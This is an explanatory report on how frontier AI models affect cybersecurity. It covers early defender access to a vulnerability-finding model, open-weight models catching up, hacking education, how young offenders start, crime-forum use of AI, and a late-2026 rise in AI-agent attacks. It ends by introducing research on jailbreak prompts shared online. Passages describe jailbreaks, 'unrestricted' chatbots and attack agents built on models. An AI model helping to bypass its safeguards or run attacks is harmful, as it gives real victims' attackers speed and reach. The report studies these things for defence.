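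Mosk also compared the 13 firms with 26 large companies outside China and found an increase of only about 40%. This comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller at first, about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, so the short period probably explains much of the difference between the two comparisons. The 26 companies, unlike the Chinese firms, could also use the leading public American models, so the 40% may be nearer to what Mythos Preview added to tools already on the market.

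Early access seems to have been only part of the cause, judging by the records of who found each flaw. The firms' teams published about 4 of their own finds a month per firm before access and 32 afterwards, as expected if the model was helping them. But reports from outsiders, who did not have the model, also roughly tripled. Most of that increase came from people who had not reported any flaws in 2024.

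Established outside researchers turned to other companies' code. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it than comparable researchers without that focus, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. Mosk warns that part of the decline may have started before the launch. If the rest was a response to Glasswing, companies outside the programme also benefited.

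Finding more flaws would help little if repairs slowed down, but Mosk found no sign that they did. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, records how long each repair takes. Its records rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the Glasswing firms. Distributors of the Linux operating system also passed on fixes for flaws in these firms' software as quickly as before.

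However, these records include only flaws that somebody had already fixed. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 firms together made about 470 extra disclosures a month. At that rate, it would take nearly two years to disclose 10,000 flaws, although the two figures don't count exactly the same flaws. Many flaws could therefore be waiting for repair without appearing in Mosk's results.

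### More disclosures, but no more attacks

The extra disclosures also gave attackers more flaws to study. Mosk checked whether attackers used them, and the results depend somewhat on the comparison group.

| At the Glasswing firms after access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
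| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No clear change |

The share of disclosed flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds at the Glasswing firms compared with Chinese firms, but this does not mean that attacks fell by two thirds. If a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit two, the share is 2%. If it then discloses 200 more that no attacker uses, the share drops to 0.7%, even though attackers still exploit two. Mosk thinks something like this happened. The Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

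Flaws that were already under attack when they became public show the same pattern. If the model had been finding such flaws before attackers did, their number should have fallen, but it stayed at about four a month. A fall might take longer to appear, because attackers probably developed many of the exploits they used in mid-2026 before the launch. With so few cases, even a large drop would be hard to detect within six months.

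It is still good news for disclosure that there is no sign of a rise in exploited flaws, even though attackers had many more exploits to choose from. Compared with the 26 non-Chinese firms, the number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws, which fits Cyentia's finding that they ignore most flaws with published code. However, the counts are small enough that Mosk can rule out only a doubling of attacks, and a rise of, say, 30% could have gone unnoticed.

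Mosk calls the fall in the share of flaws exploited suggestive rather than established. Only 13 firms had access, so a few unusual ones could affect the result. Anthropic did not choose them at random, and they were much larger than the Chinese firms and worked under different disclosure rules. The data also don't show when users installed the patches, so disclosing and repairing more flaws may not yet have made people safer.

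### How long the lead lasts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers have a comparable model. Attackers could get one by downloading an open-weight model, since these usually catch up with closed models after some months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this delay at four to seven months for hacking skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

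AISI reached the lower figure by giving models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw or breaking a code. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM 5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer simulations and nobody was defending the networks. GLM 5.2 was also cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a long run compared with $85 for either Claude model.

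AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict when open-weight models would match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. GLM 5.2 was still far behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, scoring 21.4 compared with 57.2, according to Mosk. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used ExploitBench to test how well models write exploits for given flaws.

The next version, GLM 5.3, closed most of that gap. Axios reported on 14 August, in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), that Z.ai had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and was giving selected security partners access. Z.ai soon released the model for anyone to download. Blanco reports that in one test, GLM 5.3 wrote exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in *GLM-5.3 and the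 spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had reason to stress the danger, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports their assessment of the model's abilities.

Defenders in Project Glasswing therefore had a lead of about five months from the announcement, or slightly more if they had started using the model in March. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer estimate, placing GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of several tests. The delay also depends on the task. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, outperformed GLM 5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder.

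The difference between four and seven months matters a great deal because repairs take up most of the time. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw that the Zero Day Initiative had reported. If a firm found a flaw on the first day of its lead and took that long to fix it, and organisations then patched half of the remaining computers every 22 days, about 27% of the computers would have the patch after four months and about 96% after seven. For a product where patching half of the remaining computers takes 900 days, only about 7% would have the patch even after seven months. Firms may fix flaws they find themselves faster, but they would have less time to fix and distribute patches for flaws found late in the period.

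Once defenders' lead ends, attackers with a comparable model could find many of the remaining flaws on their own, which strengthens the argument from rediscovery for repairing them early. They could also learn from every patch defenders published in the meantime. Early access therefore leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find in the systems of people who install patches promptly, while people who don't still have flaws that attackers can look up. Mosk's exploitation data cover flaws published up to August 2026, the month Z.ai introduced GLM 5.3, so they come mostly from the period when defenders still had the lead.

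## What students learn in hacking classes and what they do with it

A patch protects a computer only if someone installs it, and universities train many of the people who do. Some university teachers believe that students defend a system better if they have first attacked one. Dornseif, Gärtner and colleagues (2005) complained in *An Offensive Approach to Teaching Information Security* that many security courses were too theoretical or out of date. They wanted students to gain practical experience of how security systems fail.

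A course on attacks teaches students the mistakes people make when building systems, whereas a course on defence teaches the correct way to build them. A student who knows that Slotbook should check a visitor's identity on every page may still overlook a page that lacks the check. Using such a gap to open a record on a practice copy may prompt the student to look for the same gap in the next program. Alashwali (2014), in *Incorporating Hacking Projects in Computer and Information Security Education*, calls this a security mindset, Schneier's term for the habit of thinking about how things can be made to fail. *Why You Should Start with the Offense* accepts that both kinds of course teach the same core concepts, but argues for teaching attacks on the grounds that it makes students more resilient and keeps them learning.

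Students generally like these classes. Alashwali had 39 undergraduates in Saudi Arabia do group projects on known attacks, and 35 said they enjoyed the project. Of the 37 who answered another question, 29 said the project had helped them understand the principles of security. But they had not taken the course without the project, so they had nothing to compare it with.

### An experiment with two courses

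Mink (2009), in *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (a comparison of ways to teach computer security), tested the claim with a randomised experiment. In March 2007, Mink held two three-day courses at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, one stressing attacks and the other defences. Mink chose about 40 students from more than 100 applicants, grouped them by their score on a knowledge test, and randomly assigned them to the courses. The students did not know they were in an experiment or that there were two versions of the course.

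Both groups took the same final test. Each student played an administrator who had just taken charge of a company's computer, and had to find 12 planted faults and carry out three other tasks. The faults included weak passwords, an extra account with full privileges, and log files that anyone could alter. One was a decoy, a harmless file that a scanner would report as malicious software, which Mink used to see who would investigate the warning instead of believing it. The test therefore measured defensive work, which is what the teachers' claim is about.

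The results leaned towards the attack course, but Mink called the difference "not significant enough" and wanted to collect more data. Mink repeated the study in 2008 at Aachen and Mannheim. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) also reported a tendency in favour of teaching attacks.

With so few students, chance could easily produce such a tendency or hide a real benefit. If attack training raised scores by half a standard deviation, the average student who took it would score higher than about 69% of the defence group. Even then, with 20 students in each course, researchers would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in three. They would need about 64 in each course to find one four times in five.

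The courses were also very similar. Administrators use many of the same tools as intruders, for instance to look for weak passwords, so Mink found it hard to separate attack from defence and gave both groups many of the same exercises. In the lesson on malicious software, everyone installed a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence. The attack group then studied the code of a worm, while the defence group practised searching for rootkits. Since both groups learned some attacks, the experiment probably understated any effect of attack training. But Mink had taught attacks since 2003, liked the results, and designed both courses, which may have favoured the attack group.

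Some later papers describe the benefit more confidently than this experiment justifies. Alashwali cites it as suggesting that attack-based teaching gave students a better understanding of security. *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education* (Hynninen, 2023) says the approach has been "demonstrated to lead to better learning results". *Using network packet generators and snort rules for teaching denial of service* (Trabelsi and Alketbi, 2013) does report a "significant improvement" in students' performance after a course added attack exercises. But the students also practised detecting the attacks, so the improvement may have come from the defensive exercise or from more practice.

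### An hour as an attacker

Most people who have to install updates and choose passwords will never take a security course. Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues (2023) tried a much shorter lesson on office workers with no background in computing, described in *Security Awareness Training Through Experiencing the Adversarial Mindset*. Each participant played an intruder at an invented company, following a guide that explained every step. They got in through an outdated program in one exercise and an employee's predictable password in the other. Half of them finished within 54 minutes, including the questionnaires.

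The 34 people who completed the study answered the same questions before and after the training, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Average answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How likely a security breach is | 5.07 | 6.23 |
| How serious a breach would be | 4.67 | 5.98 |
| How concerned they are about breaches | 5.39 | 5.87 |
| How well precautions work | 5.67 | 6.01 |
| How costly precautions are, in effort or money | 4.06 | 4.50 |
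| Whether they intend to follow security rules | 6.13 | 6.44 |

Afterward, the participants were much more convinced of the danger but only slightly more willing to follow the rules. Their willingness was already close to the top of the scale, so it had little room to rise. When asked whether their view of security had changed, 12 people mentioned how easy hacking could be, and 10 said it had changed little or not at all.

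The rise in intentions was statistically significant, but Dalgaard and colleagues had no control group, so an ordinary talk about passwords might have raised them as much. They also found their participants through their own professional networks, and people who know what a researcher hopes to hear may give more favorable answers the second time.

Even sincere intentions protect people only if participants act on them. Checking later whether participants had installed updates or replaced reused passwords would have been far more informative, and Dalgaard and colleagues recommend that future studies measure behaviour. Better habits would help most with products that users must update themselves.

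### What the network logs recorded

Teachers have better evidence of what students do after an attack class than of how well they later defend systems. *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011) describes exercises on an isolated practice network. Students carried out denial-of-service attacks, which stop a computer or network from working properly, and man-in-the-middle attacks, which let someone secretly intercept traffic between two other machines. Each time students did the exercises, their laptops sent considerably more malicious packets (small units of network traffic) into the university's ordinary network.

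Trabelsi (2012), in *Switch's CAM Table Poisoning Attack*, reported a similar rise in malicious traffic after lessons on another attack. The traffic targeted the university's switches, which pass data between computers on the network.

Trabelsi and Ibrahim (2013), in *Teaching ethical hacking in information security curriculum*, taught three denial-of-service attacks, again on an isolated network. According to Alashwali, about 85% of their students said they had tried the attack outside the lab, and about the same share said the exercises had helped them understand the theory. The university's intrusion detection system detected considerably more of these attacks each semester after the lesson.

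In *Ethical hacking in information security curricula* (2016), Trabelsi and McCoey examined survey answers and logs of students' malicious activity. They concluded that there was "potentially a high risk" of inappropriate and illegal behaviour after hacking classes, but still recommended teaching both attack and defence.

The timing is good evidence that the lessons prompted the attacks. A rise in malicious traffic after one lesson could have many causes, but a rise after every lesson, in the technique just taught, is harder to attribute to chance. A before-and-after comparison still can't show how many students would have found the attack online and tried it anyway. To learn that, researchers would have to monitor the laptops of similar students who had not taken the class.

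Packet counts are also a poor measure of how many people were involved, because a single laptop running an attack tool can send thousands of packets. The survey is a better guide, and it suggests that most of the class tried the attack. But "outside the lab" covers very different acts. A student who attacks one of their own computers from another at home harms nobody, while one who tries the same thing on the campus network may cut off classmates or read their messages.

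The logs show that some students did use the campus network, but not that anyone stole anything or attacked strangers. Soon after a lesson, curiosity seems a more likely motive than profit. Not all of these students should be counted as criminals, but the classes could still do harm even if the students didn't intend any.

Trabelsi wrote or co-wrote all these studies, so they may describe some of the same students, and other universities may have different experiences. Trabelsi, Parambil and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching DNS Spoofing Attack Using a Hands-on Cybersecurity Approach*, used a practice network simulated in software to teach an attack that sends people to the wrong website. They again found that students performed better and that the exercise "raised significant ethical issues".

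### What students say they will do

Alashwali asked the 39 students in Saudi Arabia whether they agreed that they might use their new skills against real systems in a way that caused damage or loss. Thirty (77%) disagreed, four were neutral and five agreed. Five students willing to do damage would be a lot for one class, but some of them may have misread the statement. It followed six statements about the project that most students had agreed with, so a student answering quickly could easily have agreed with this one too.

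Alashwali also asked what would stop them. Of the 38 who answered, 35 chose religious reasons, 31 ethical reasons, 22 the lack of an incentive and 18 fear of the law. One said nothing could stop her. Even if the 22 who chose the lack of an incentive answered honestly, their answers may not last, since a graduate who loses a job or is offered money may have an incentive the student lacked.

The survey was anonymous, which should have made it easier to answer honestly, but the students were answering their own teacher after signing a pledge to behave. Alashwali also notes that the class was unusual because all the students were women who had studied religion throughout their schooling.

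Alashwali's survey and the one at Trabelsi's university asked about different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A student who had tried an attack on a friend's laptop for fun could truthfully tell Trabelsi and Ibrahim that they had used it outside the lab and also tell Alashwali that they would never cause damage or loss. Good intentions may therefore do little to prevent the kind of misuse that the logs recorded.

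A survey of one class would also probably miss rare but serious offenders. If one student in 200 went on to commit a major crime, about four out of five classes of 39 would contain no such student. A teacher could run the course for years without a known incident and still train someone who later does a great deal of harm.

Hynninen studied a larger group, using 110 essays that students in Finland wrote at the end of a basic security course between 2019 and 2023. The course mostly covered attacks, including cracking passwords and creating a fake website to collect them. Students described what they had learned and how they would use it. Hynninen counted 82 essays that described defensive skills or knowledge and 54 that described offensive ones; some described both. Only four described learning a practical hacking skill without making the student's ethical position clear.

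Hynninen concluded that most students described their learning in an ethically sound way in their essays. However, they handed in the essays for course credit, and a student who planned to steal passwords would be unlikely to say so. The essays are better evidence that most students understood they were supposed to learn defence, even though they spent much of their time attacking.

Hynninen also calls the fear that such teaching produces criminals mostly anecdotal. That is fair if it means serious crime, but Trabelsi's logs do record misuse, even if they come from few classes. Hynninen cites Trabelsi and McCoey only for their view that security courses increasingly need to include attacks. As Hynninen notes, few studies follow students' behaviour. A class survey also can't show how people who turned to crime learned their skills.

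### Whether beginners should learn to attack

People disagree most about teaching hacking to students in their first years at university. Ramezanifarkhani, who teaches computer security at Kristiania in Norway, argues in *Why we should not teach hacking to IT bachelor students* (2023) that they know too little to benefit. An ethical hacker (someone who looks for weaknesses with good intentions) needs to understand operating systems, networks, databases and much else. Ramezanifarkhani compares an early hacking course to teaching surgery in the first years of education, and adds that many of the students will never need the skill.

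Ramezanifarkhani also worries about how beginners will interpret "ethical". An ethical hacker may choose a target without being hired by it, and people disagree about what is ethical. A penetration tester tests an organisation's defences at its request, then helps to improve them. When Ramezanifarkhani asked a group of bachelor students to explain the difference, they answered that hacking was cool. Ramezanifarkhani wants universities to encourage the penetration tester's way of thinking.

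Penetration testers use many of the same techniques as hackers, so this proposal partly amounts to teaching attacks later and under a different name. The name could matter if it led students to ask permission before touching a system. Trabelsi's logs suggest that many students need to learn this, but nobody has shown that students misuse their skills less after a course in "testing" than after one in "hacking".

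Teachers who favour attack classes reply that criminals will learn these methods whether or not universities teach them. Hynninen cites Radziwill and colleagues for this argument, though they also warned that it is dangerous to give young people such tools before they have learned to reason about ethics. Mink repeats Hobbs's similar argument that dishonest people already know how to defeat locks, and adds that any security technique can serve good or bad purposes and that companies now pay for attacks on their own systems. Attitudes have changed a great deal since 1995, when Dan Farmer's employer dismissed him for releasing SATAN, a program that administrators could use to scan their networks for weaknesses.

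Hobbs's argument is weaker for students than for professional burglars, because a first-year student is often not yet a skilled attacker and might never have looked for the technique. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, such a student may be in the "Goldilocks zone", able to use an attack but unlikely to discover it alone. Attacks rose after each of Trabelsi's lessons, as one would expect if teaching gave students both the idea and the ability.

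Beginners don't need much background to carry out an attack from a good guide, as Dalgaard and colleagues showed with their office workers. This weakens the comparison with surgery, but it doesn't settle when to teach. Students can do damage before they understand what they are doing, as Ramezanifarkhani fears, but a university can't keep the ability from them by postponing a course, because they can follow free tutorials at home. Dalgaard and colleagues justified giving their participants real tools by pointing to such tutorials, and chose flaws that were already several years old.

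Mink noticed that students without prior knowledge took much longer over the practical exercises than other students, which supports teaching networks and programming first. Hynninen instead taught attacks to students with little or no experience, starting with simple tasks such as forging a signature on paper and adding technical ones later. A teacher could test these approaches by giving the attack exercises to some students in the first year and to others in the third, then comparing their defensive skills and their behaviour on the network.

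Until someone does this, the case for waiting is strongest where the course is compulsory and the exercises come with ready-made tools, because a large class then includes many people who will never do security work but could still run the tools. An early lesson that explains an attack, or demonstrates it on the teacher's own machines, would help beginners understand some of how it works with less temptation to misuse it.

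### The rules teachers have adopted

Almost every teacher who writes about these classes recommends an isolated network. Mink disconnected the classroom from the rest of the university while students used dangerous tools, and had students work in virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Alashwali allowed students to attack wireless networks only with isolated test equipment, and websites only if they were on the student's own machine or belonged to the student. Students could use other people's accounts only with permission.

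Isolation prevents accidents during a lesson, but it can't stop a student from using the technique elsewhere. The clearest evidence about any of the rules comes from Trabelsi's university, which was attacked from the laptops of students who had learned the attacks on an isolated network.

Many teachers ask students to promise in writing to follow the rules. Alashwali's students signed such a pledge and a second form saying that they knew Saudi Arabia's law on computer crime. Mink thinks a signed declaration can make the consequences clearer to students and protect the organiser legally. A declaration can protect the organiser even if it changes nobody's behaviour, so its popularity among universities is not evidence that it prevents attacks.

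Teachers also explain the law. An instructor at Gustavus Adolphus College in the United States tells students that felony convictions for computer crime are rare, but that some people the instructor has known became "essentially unemployable". That warning may impress students more than a list of offences. In Alashwali's class, which had received a presentation and handouts on the law, fewer than half of the students said fear of the law would stop them, while most named religion or ethics. Teachers may therefore deter misuse better by explaining whom an attack hurts than by describing the punishment.

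Hynninen tried something close to this in the last of the four years, adding short questions about the legal and illegal uses of each tool to the exercises while keeping the technical tasks the same. Students may have written more about ethics in their final essays as a result. The test was rough, because a different group took the course each year, and people who have answered questions about ethics all term will naturally mention ethics at the end. Hynninen did not measure whether students behaved differently.

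Supervision addresses the simpler problem that students may not know what their university allows. Hynninen cites Logan and Clarkson, who found that most students were unaware of the university's rules for using its computers and advised that students practise attacks only under supervision. With enough supervision, teachers can set bold tasks. Dimkov and colleagues, whom Hynninen also cites, challenged students to break into offices and steal staff laptops on campus. The students became more aware of security measures and considered the exercise neither harmful nor especially useful.

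Some American universities require a background check before students may take a hacking class, according to Mink. The check can exclude people with a criminal record, but it can't identify students who have never been caught or who first feel tempted to misuse what they learned after the class.

Pike (2013), in *The “Ethics” of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, looked for measures outside the classroom that could keep students from committing crimes with what they had learned. Supporters of these courses had argued that the ethics training already spread through the curriculum prepared students well enough. Measures outside the classroom could in principle reach students when no teacher is watching, which is when Trabelsi's students seem to have used their skills. But according to Hynninen, Pike's study rests on the opinions of security professionals, so it can't be used to determine which measures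 work.

Universities could test most of these rules with records that many of them already keep. A university that teaches the same attack to several classes could randomly choose half of them to sign an agreement or discuss the attack's victims. It could then count how many laptops from each class later attacked the campus network. Counting laptops rather than packets would keep one persistent student from skewing the result. The count would miss attacks students made from home, so the university would also have to survey them anonymously, as Trabelsi and Ibrahim did, and ask what they had attacked and whether they had permission.

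## How people who commit computer crime learned to do it

Few researchers follow students after a hacking class, so police and criminologists have instead asked known offenders how they began. The UK National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on police intelligence, earlier academic studies and interviews with offenders. The agency warned that it had interviewed relatively few people. *Professional Security*, a trade magazine, reported that it interviewed eight.

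### What offenders told the police

The average suspect in the agency's computer crime investigations in 2015 was 17, compared with 37 in its drugs cases. The BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* reports that many offenders started on websites about cheating at or modifying games, and some moved on to criminal hacking forums. Sellers openly advertised denial-of-service attacks for hire and remote access Trojans, programs that secretly give one person control of another's computer. These cost little or nothing and came with step-by-step tutorials. Money mattered less to the offenders than completing a challenge and building a reputation. One, who later went to prison, told officers, "it made me popular, I enjoyed the feeling".

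Five years later, the National Crime Agency was more definite about the tutorials. Its *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) called it almost certain (at least 95% probable on the agency's scale) that hired attacks, similar services and instructional videos had made it easier to get into computer crime. The report also found that young offenders frequently learned to use the tools from videos before they talked to anyone on a forum.

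Public teaching material was therefore often part of how people began. But the judgement covers services and videos together, so the effect of instructions cannot be separated from that of a ready-made tool. Arbaugh and colleagues had the same problem with "scripting". A video about renting an attack may also teach very little about how the attack works, since the customer only needs to know where to pay and what to type.

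Many of the young people had first been victims, or friends of victims. For example, an opponent knocked a child out of an online game, and the child looked up how to do the same and took revenge. A child with that motive would probably keep searching if one video disappeared.

Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, surveyed 23 people whom British police had warned about cybercrime. Sixteen said they had got involved through their own research, ten through friends from online games and nine through forums or other online communities, with some choosing several answers. Many therefore started on their own initiative, but the survey doesn't show what they learned, because "own research" could mean studying a tutorial, experimenting at home or searching for a site to pay.

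When the 2017 report came out, Gavin Millard of the security company Tenable objected to the idea that curiosity and a talent for computers lead to crime. Millard said that many security professionals have access to some of the most advanced hacking tools and have never broken the law. Interviews with offenders do not include these professionals.

Suppose that 10,000 teenagers watch a video about renting attacks, and 50 of them then attack someone. If police interviewed those 50, all of them would mention the video, but the interviews wouldn't show that 99.5% of viewers attacked no one. They also wouldn't show how many of the 50 would have attacked someone anyway. If 40 would have learned from another video or a friend, then only ten became attackers because of this video. To learn either number, researchers would also have to study viewers who attacked no one and people who never saw the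 video.

### How many go further

Forum posts avoid part of this problem because they also cover people the police never contact. Hughes, Collier and Hutchings (2019), in *From playing games to committing crimes*, studied an underground forum about cheating at games. Using members' posts and contacts, they predicted that 49 members had a central role in crime or in activities that could lead to it.

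According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *2019 Cambridge Cybercrime Conference*, Hughes first picked out some key members by hand, choosing people who had released cracking tools or tutorials or had advertised attacks for hire. Because writing a tutorial was one of the signs of a key member, the study can't show whether reading one leads to crime. It is more useful for understanding how members' interests change. Members tended to join for the games but later spent most of their time on community activities, followed by gaming and then buying and selling. Most of those who dabbled in crime lost interest, but a minority continued.

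Police records also suggest that most people who commit minor computer crimes do not go on to serious ones. Of 67 young people involved in denial-of-service incidents that the National Crime Agency examined in 2022, eight (12%) went on to more serious computer crime. With so few cases, the true share could easily be between 6% and 22%, and the police may not know about every later offence. The agency says most young people who commit minor offences stop after contact with the police or after leaving the group that encouraged them.

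Breaking into a network takes far more skill than renting an attack. The agency thought that an interest in technology might be some young people's main reason for learning that skill. Good teaching material could therefore help this small group more than it helps the many people who only rent attacks.

They are also the people legal training might divert from crime. The agency says many young people with these interests don't know that companies would pay them to test security, and it expects that telling them would strongly deter them from offending. But its evidence for this is slight. After a hacking challenge in December 2020, most of the participants who responded said they understood the law better, which shows little about what they did next.

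### Attacks for rent

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how computer crime became a service industry. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people built their own tools. Newcomers later used other people's tools with little idea of how they worked, and many needed help to set them up. Sellers found it more profitable to provide the tool and the help together as a service. Someone can now pay a website to take Slotbook offline without knowing what kind of program Slotbook is.

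Cambridge Network's *Honour among thieves* reports that Cambridge researchers analysed hundreds of thousands of illicit deals made over two years on HackForums, the biggest forum of its kind. The researchers saw a large rise in deals during Britain's first lockdown in spring 2020. There is no reason to think tutorials suddenly improved that spring, so free time, boredom or lost income are more likely explanations.

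Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill now matters only marginally in the cybercrime economy. Its businesses have more trouble with handling customers, doing routine administration and turning the proceeds into usable money than with the technical work, and a hacking tutorial doesn't help with those tasks.

Of the 21 young offenders who told Bada and colleagues why they had committed computer crime, 13 chose fun, 12 an interesting challenge, ten improving their skills and only two money. Those who wanted to improve their skills could also have done so on a practice network.

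Fear of the police did little to restrain the offenders interviewed in 2017. They did not think about the police until officers arrested someone they knew or had heard of, according to The Independent's *Teenagers require ‘very little skill’ to become cybercriminals, report reveals*. Some gamers did not know that renting an attack was a crime. The agency's 2022 assessment is inconsistent about how many did not know, giving "most" in the summary and "a minority" in a later paragraph.

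### Warnings, adverts and seized websites

Police can warn a customer or close a site more easily than they can remove every tutorial. By 2017 the National Crime Agency had carried out or coordinated 80 visits to tell people to stop. One interviewee, who had sold attack tools, said that a warning would have stopped him. Of 188 people referred to the agency for this kind of prevention between 2017 and 2020, it knew of nine, or less than 5%, who had offended again. That count leaves out undetected offences, and many of those referred might have stopped without a warning.

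Bada and colleagues asked offenders about their behaviour after the police intervened. Of the 20 who answered, 14 reported no further offences, four reported only isolated ones and two had continued to some extent. People who attended a day-long workshop did not report significantly less offending than those who received only a visit or a letter.

These answers probably make the warnings look more effective than they were. Only 23 of the 182 people invited took part, and those who had gone back to crime had good reason to decline. Everyone in the survey had received some kind of warning, so Bada and colleagues could not compare them with people the police had left alone. About 13 months had typically passed since the first contact, and crime generally declines with age. Bada and colleagues recommend a randomised trial.

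Police have also gone after the sellers. On 19 December 2018, the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 sites that sold denial-of-service attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) identified 58 such sites under .com, .net and .org alone, and found that customers still had many to choose from after the seizures.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reviews nearly a decade of these operations. Takedowns, arrests and warnings reduced the use of rented attacks considerably, but often only briefly, because customers moved to other sites. When the largest hacking forum of the time banned adverts for the services, sellers scattered to Discord and Telegram channels. British police also bought adverts warning people who searched for denial-of-service terms that such attacks were illegal. Similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed short-term effects on the number of attacks.

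In forum posts, some customers said they had switched to another site after a police operation, while others said they had stopped or changed their practices. If many people turned to a new seller instead of learning to attack on their own, the services probably matter more to them than the tutorials do. Records of rented attacks would not include anyone who did learn.

### Whether AI has replaced the tutorial

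A chatbot could in principle replace both the tutorial and the seller by explaining an attack to a novice or writing the code. Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of this in 97,895 forum threads containing AI-related words, from November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 of the threads closely, then did a smaller update with posts up to July 2026.

Hughes and colleagues found little evidence that AI had helped novices get started. Sellers advertised chatbots that would supposedly discuss any crime, and forum users begged for free access, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had used one to learn a skill or build a working tool. People claiming to be the developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

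Novices got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI. People who could already program saved time with AI, mostly on ordinary code, because they knew what to ask for and could spot mistakes. Safeguards may also have held novices back, since forum users complained from late 2024 that jailbreaks soon stopped working.

Newcomers wanted company and a place in the community as much as information. Some members posted many long AI-written explanations of basic security ideas to improve their reputation, and others objected that they had come to the forum to talk to people.

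AI made more difference to spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams, where much of the work is repetitive writing. In 2026, forum members widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for general programming. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and people who finished a project often couldn't make money from it.

These forums are open to anyone, so organised gangs may talk elsewhere, and anyone with a profitable method has reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a working method would normally have led to guides and services for sale, and they found no such market. They also could not estimate what share of novices AI had helped. They had used a language model to label the threads in which someone used AI to overcome a barrier, but almost all of its specific labels were wrong.

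### Faster attacks in autumn 2026

The forum data end on 10 July 2026, a month before Z.ai introduced GLM 5.3. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

That changed within two months. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked" rise in AI-assisted attacks across different sectors (Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the agency said the rise began in September.

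The attackers used programs that direct AI agents through an attack, combined with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. But the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run.

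Developers originally designed these programs for red teaming, in which an organisation has its own defences attacked to test them, so this is a clear case of criminals adopting tools meant for defenders. It is less clear whether the programs let new people commit crimes. A rise like this could come from thousands of beginners or from experienced criminals attacking more targets, and the NCSC's remark about capability fits the second explanation better. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the program the NCSC said was getting the most attention.

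An agent of this kind can carry out each step of an attack and work out what went wrong, which readers of a tutorial have to do themselves. This makes it more like a rented attack, but if the user runs it on a downloaded model, there is no seller for the police to arrest and no rental site to seize. If beginners do start using such agents, the measures that have briefly reduced rented attacks may not work as well.

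For now, these agents generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders can detect them easily, though the NCSC cautions that future versions may be stealthier. The NCSC also says that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

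## How jailbreaks spread online and how fast developers close them

Hughes and colleagues studied crime forums where, from late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks soon stopped working. If that is generally true, publishing a jailbreak may help the developer, who learns what to block, more than the people who copy it. But while a jailbreak works, it is among the easiest attacks to misuse, because it is often just text that anyone can paste into a chatbot without knowing why it works.

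The number of shared jailbreaks is a poor measure of harm. Thousands of people may copy a prompt (the text a user gives a model) that no longer works, and a prompt that works may produce only a rude story.

### What people shared in 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic count of jailbreaks posted online. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, the chat service Discord, three websites that collect prompts, and two public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way. As a check, three people each sorted a random sample of 400 prompts, and they almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

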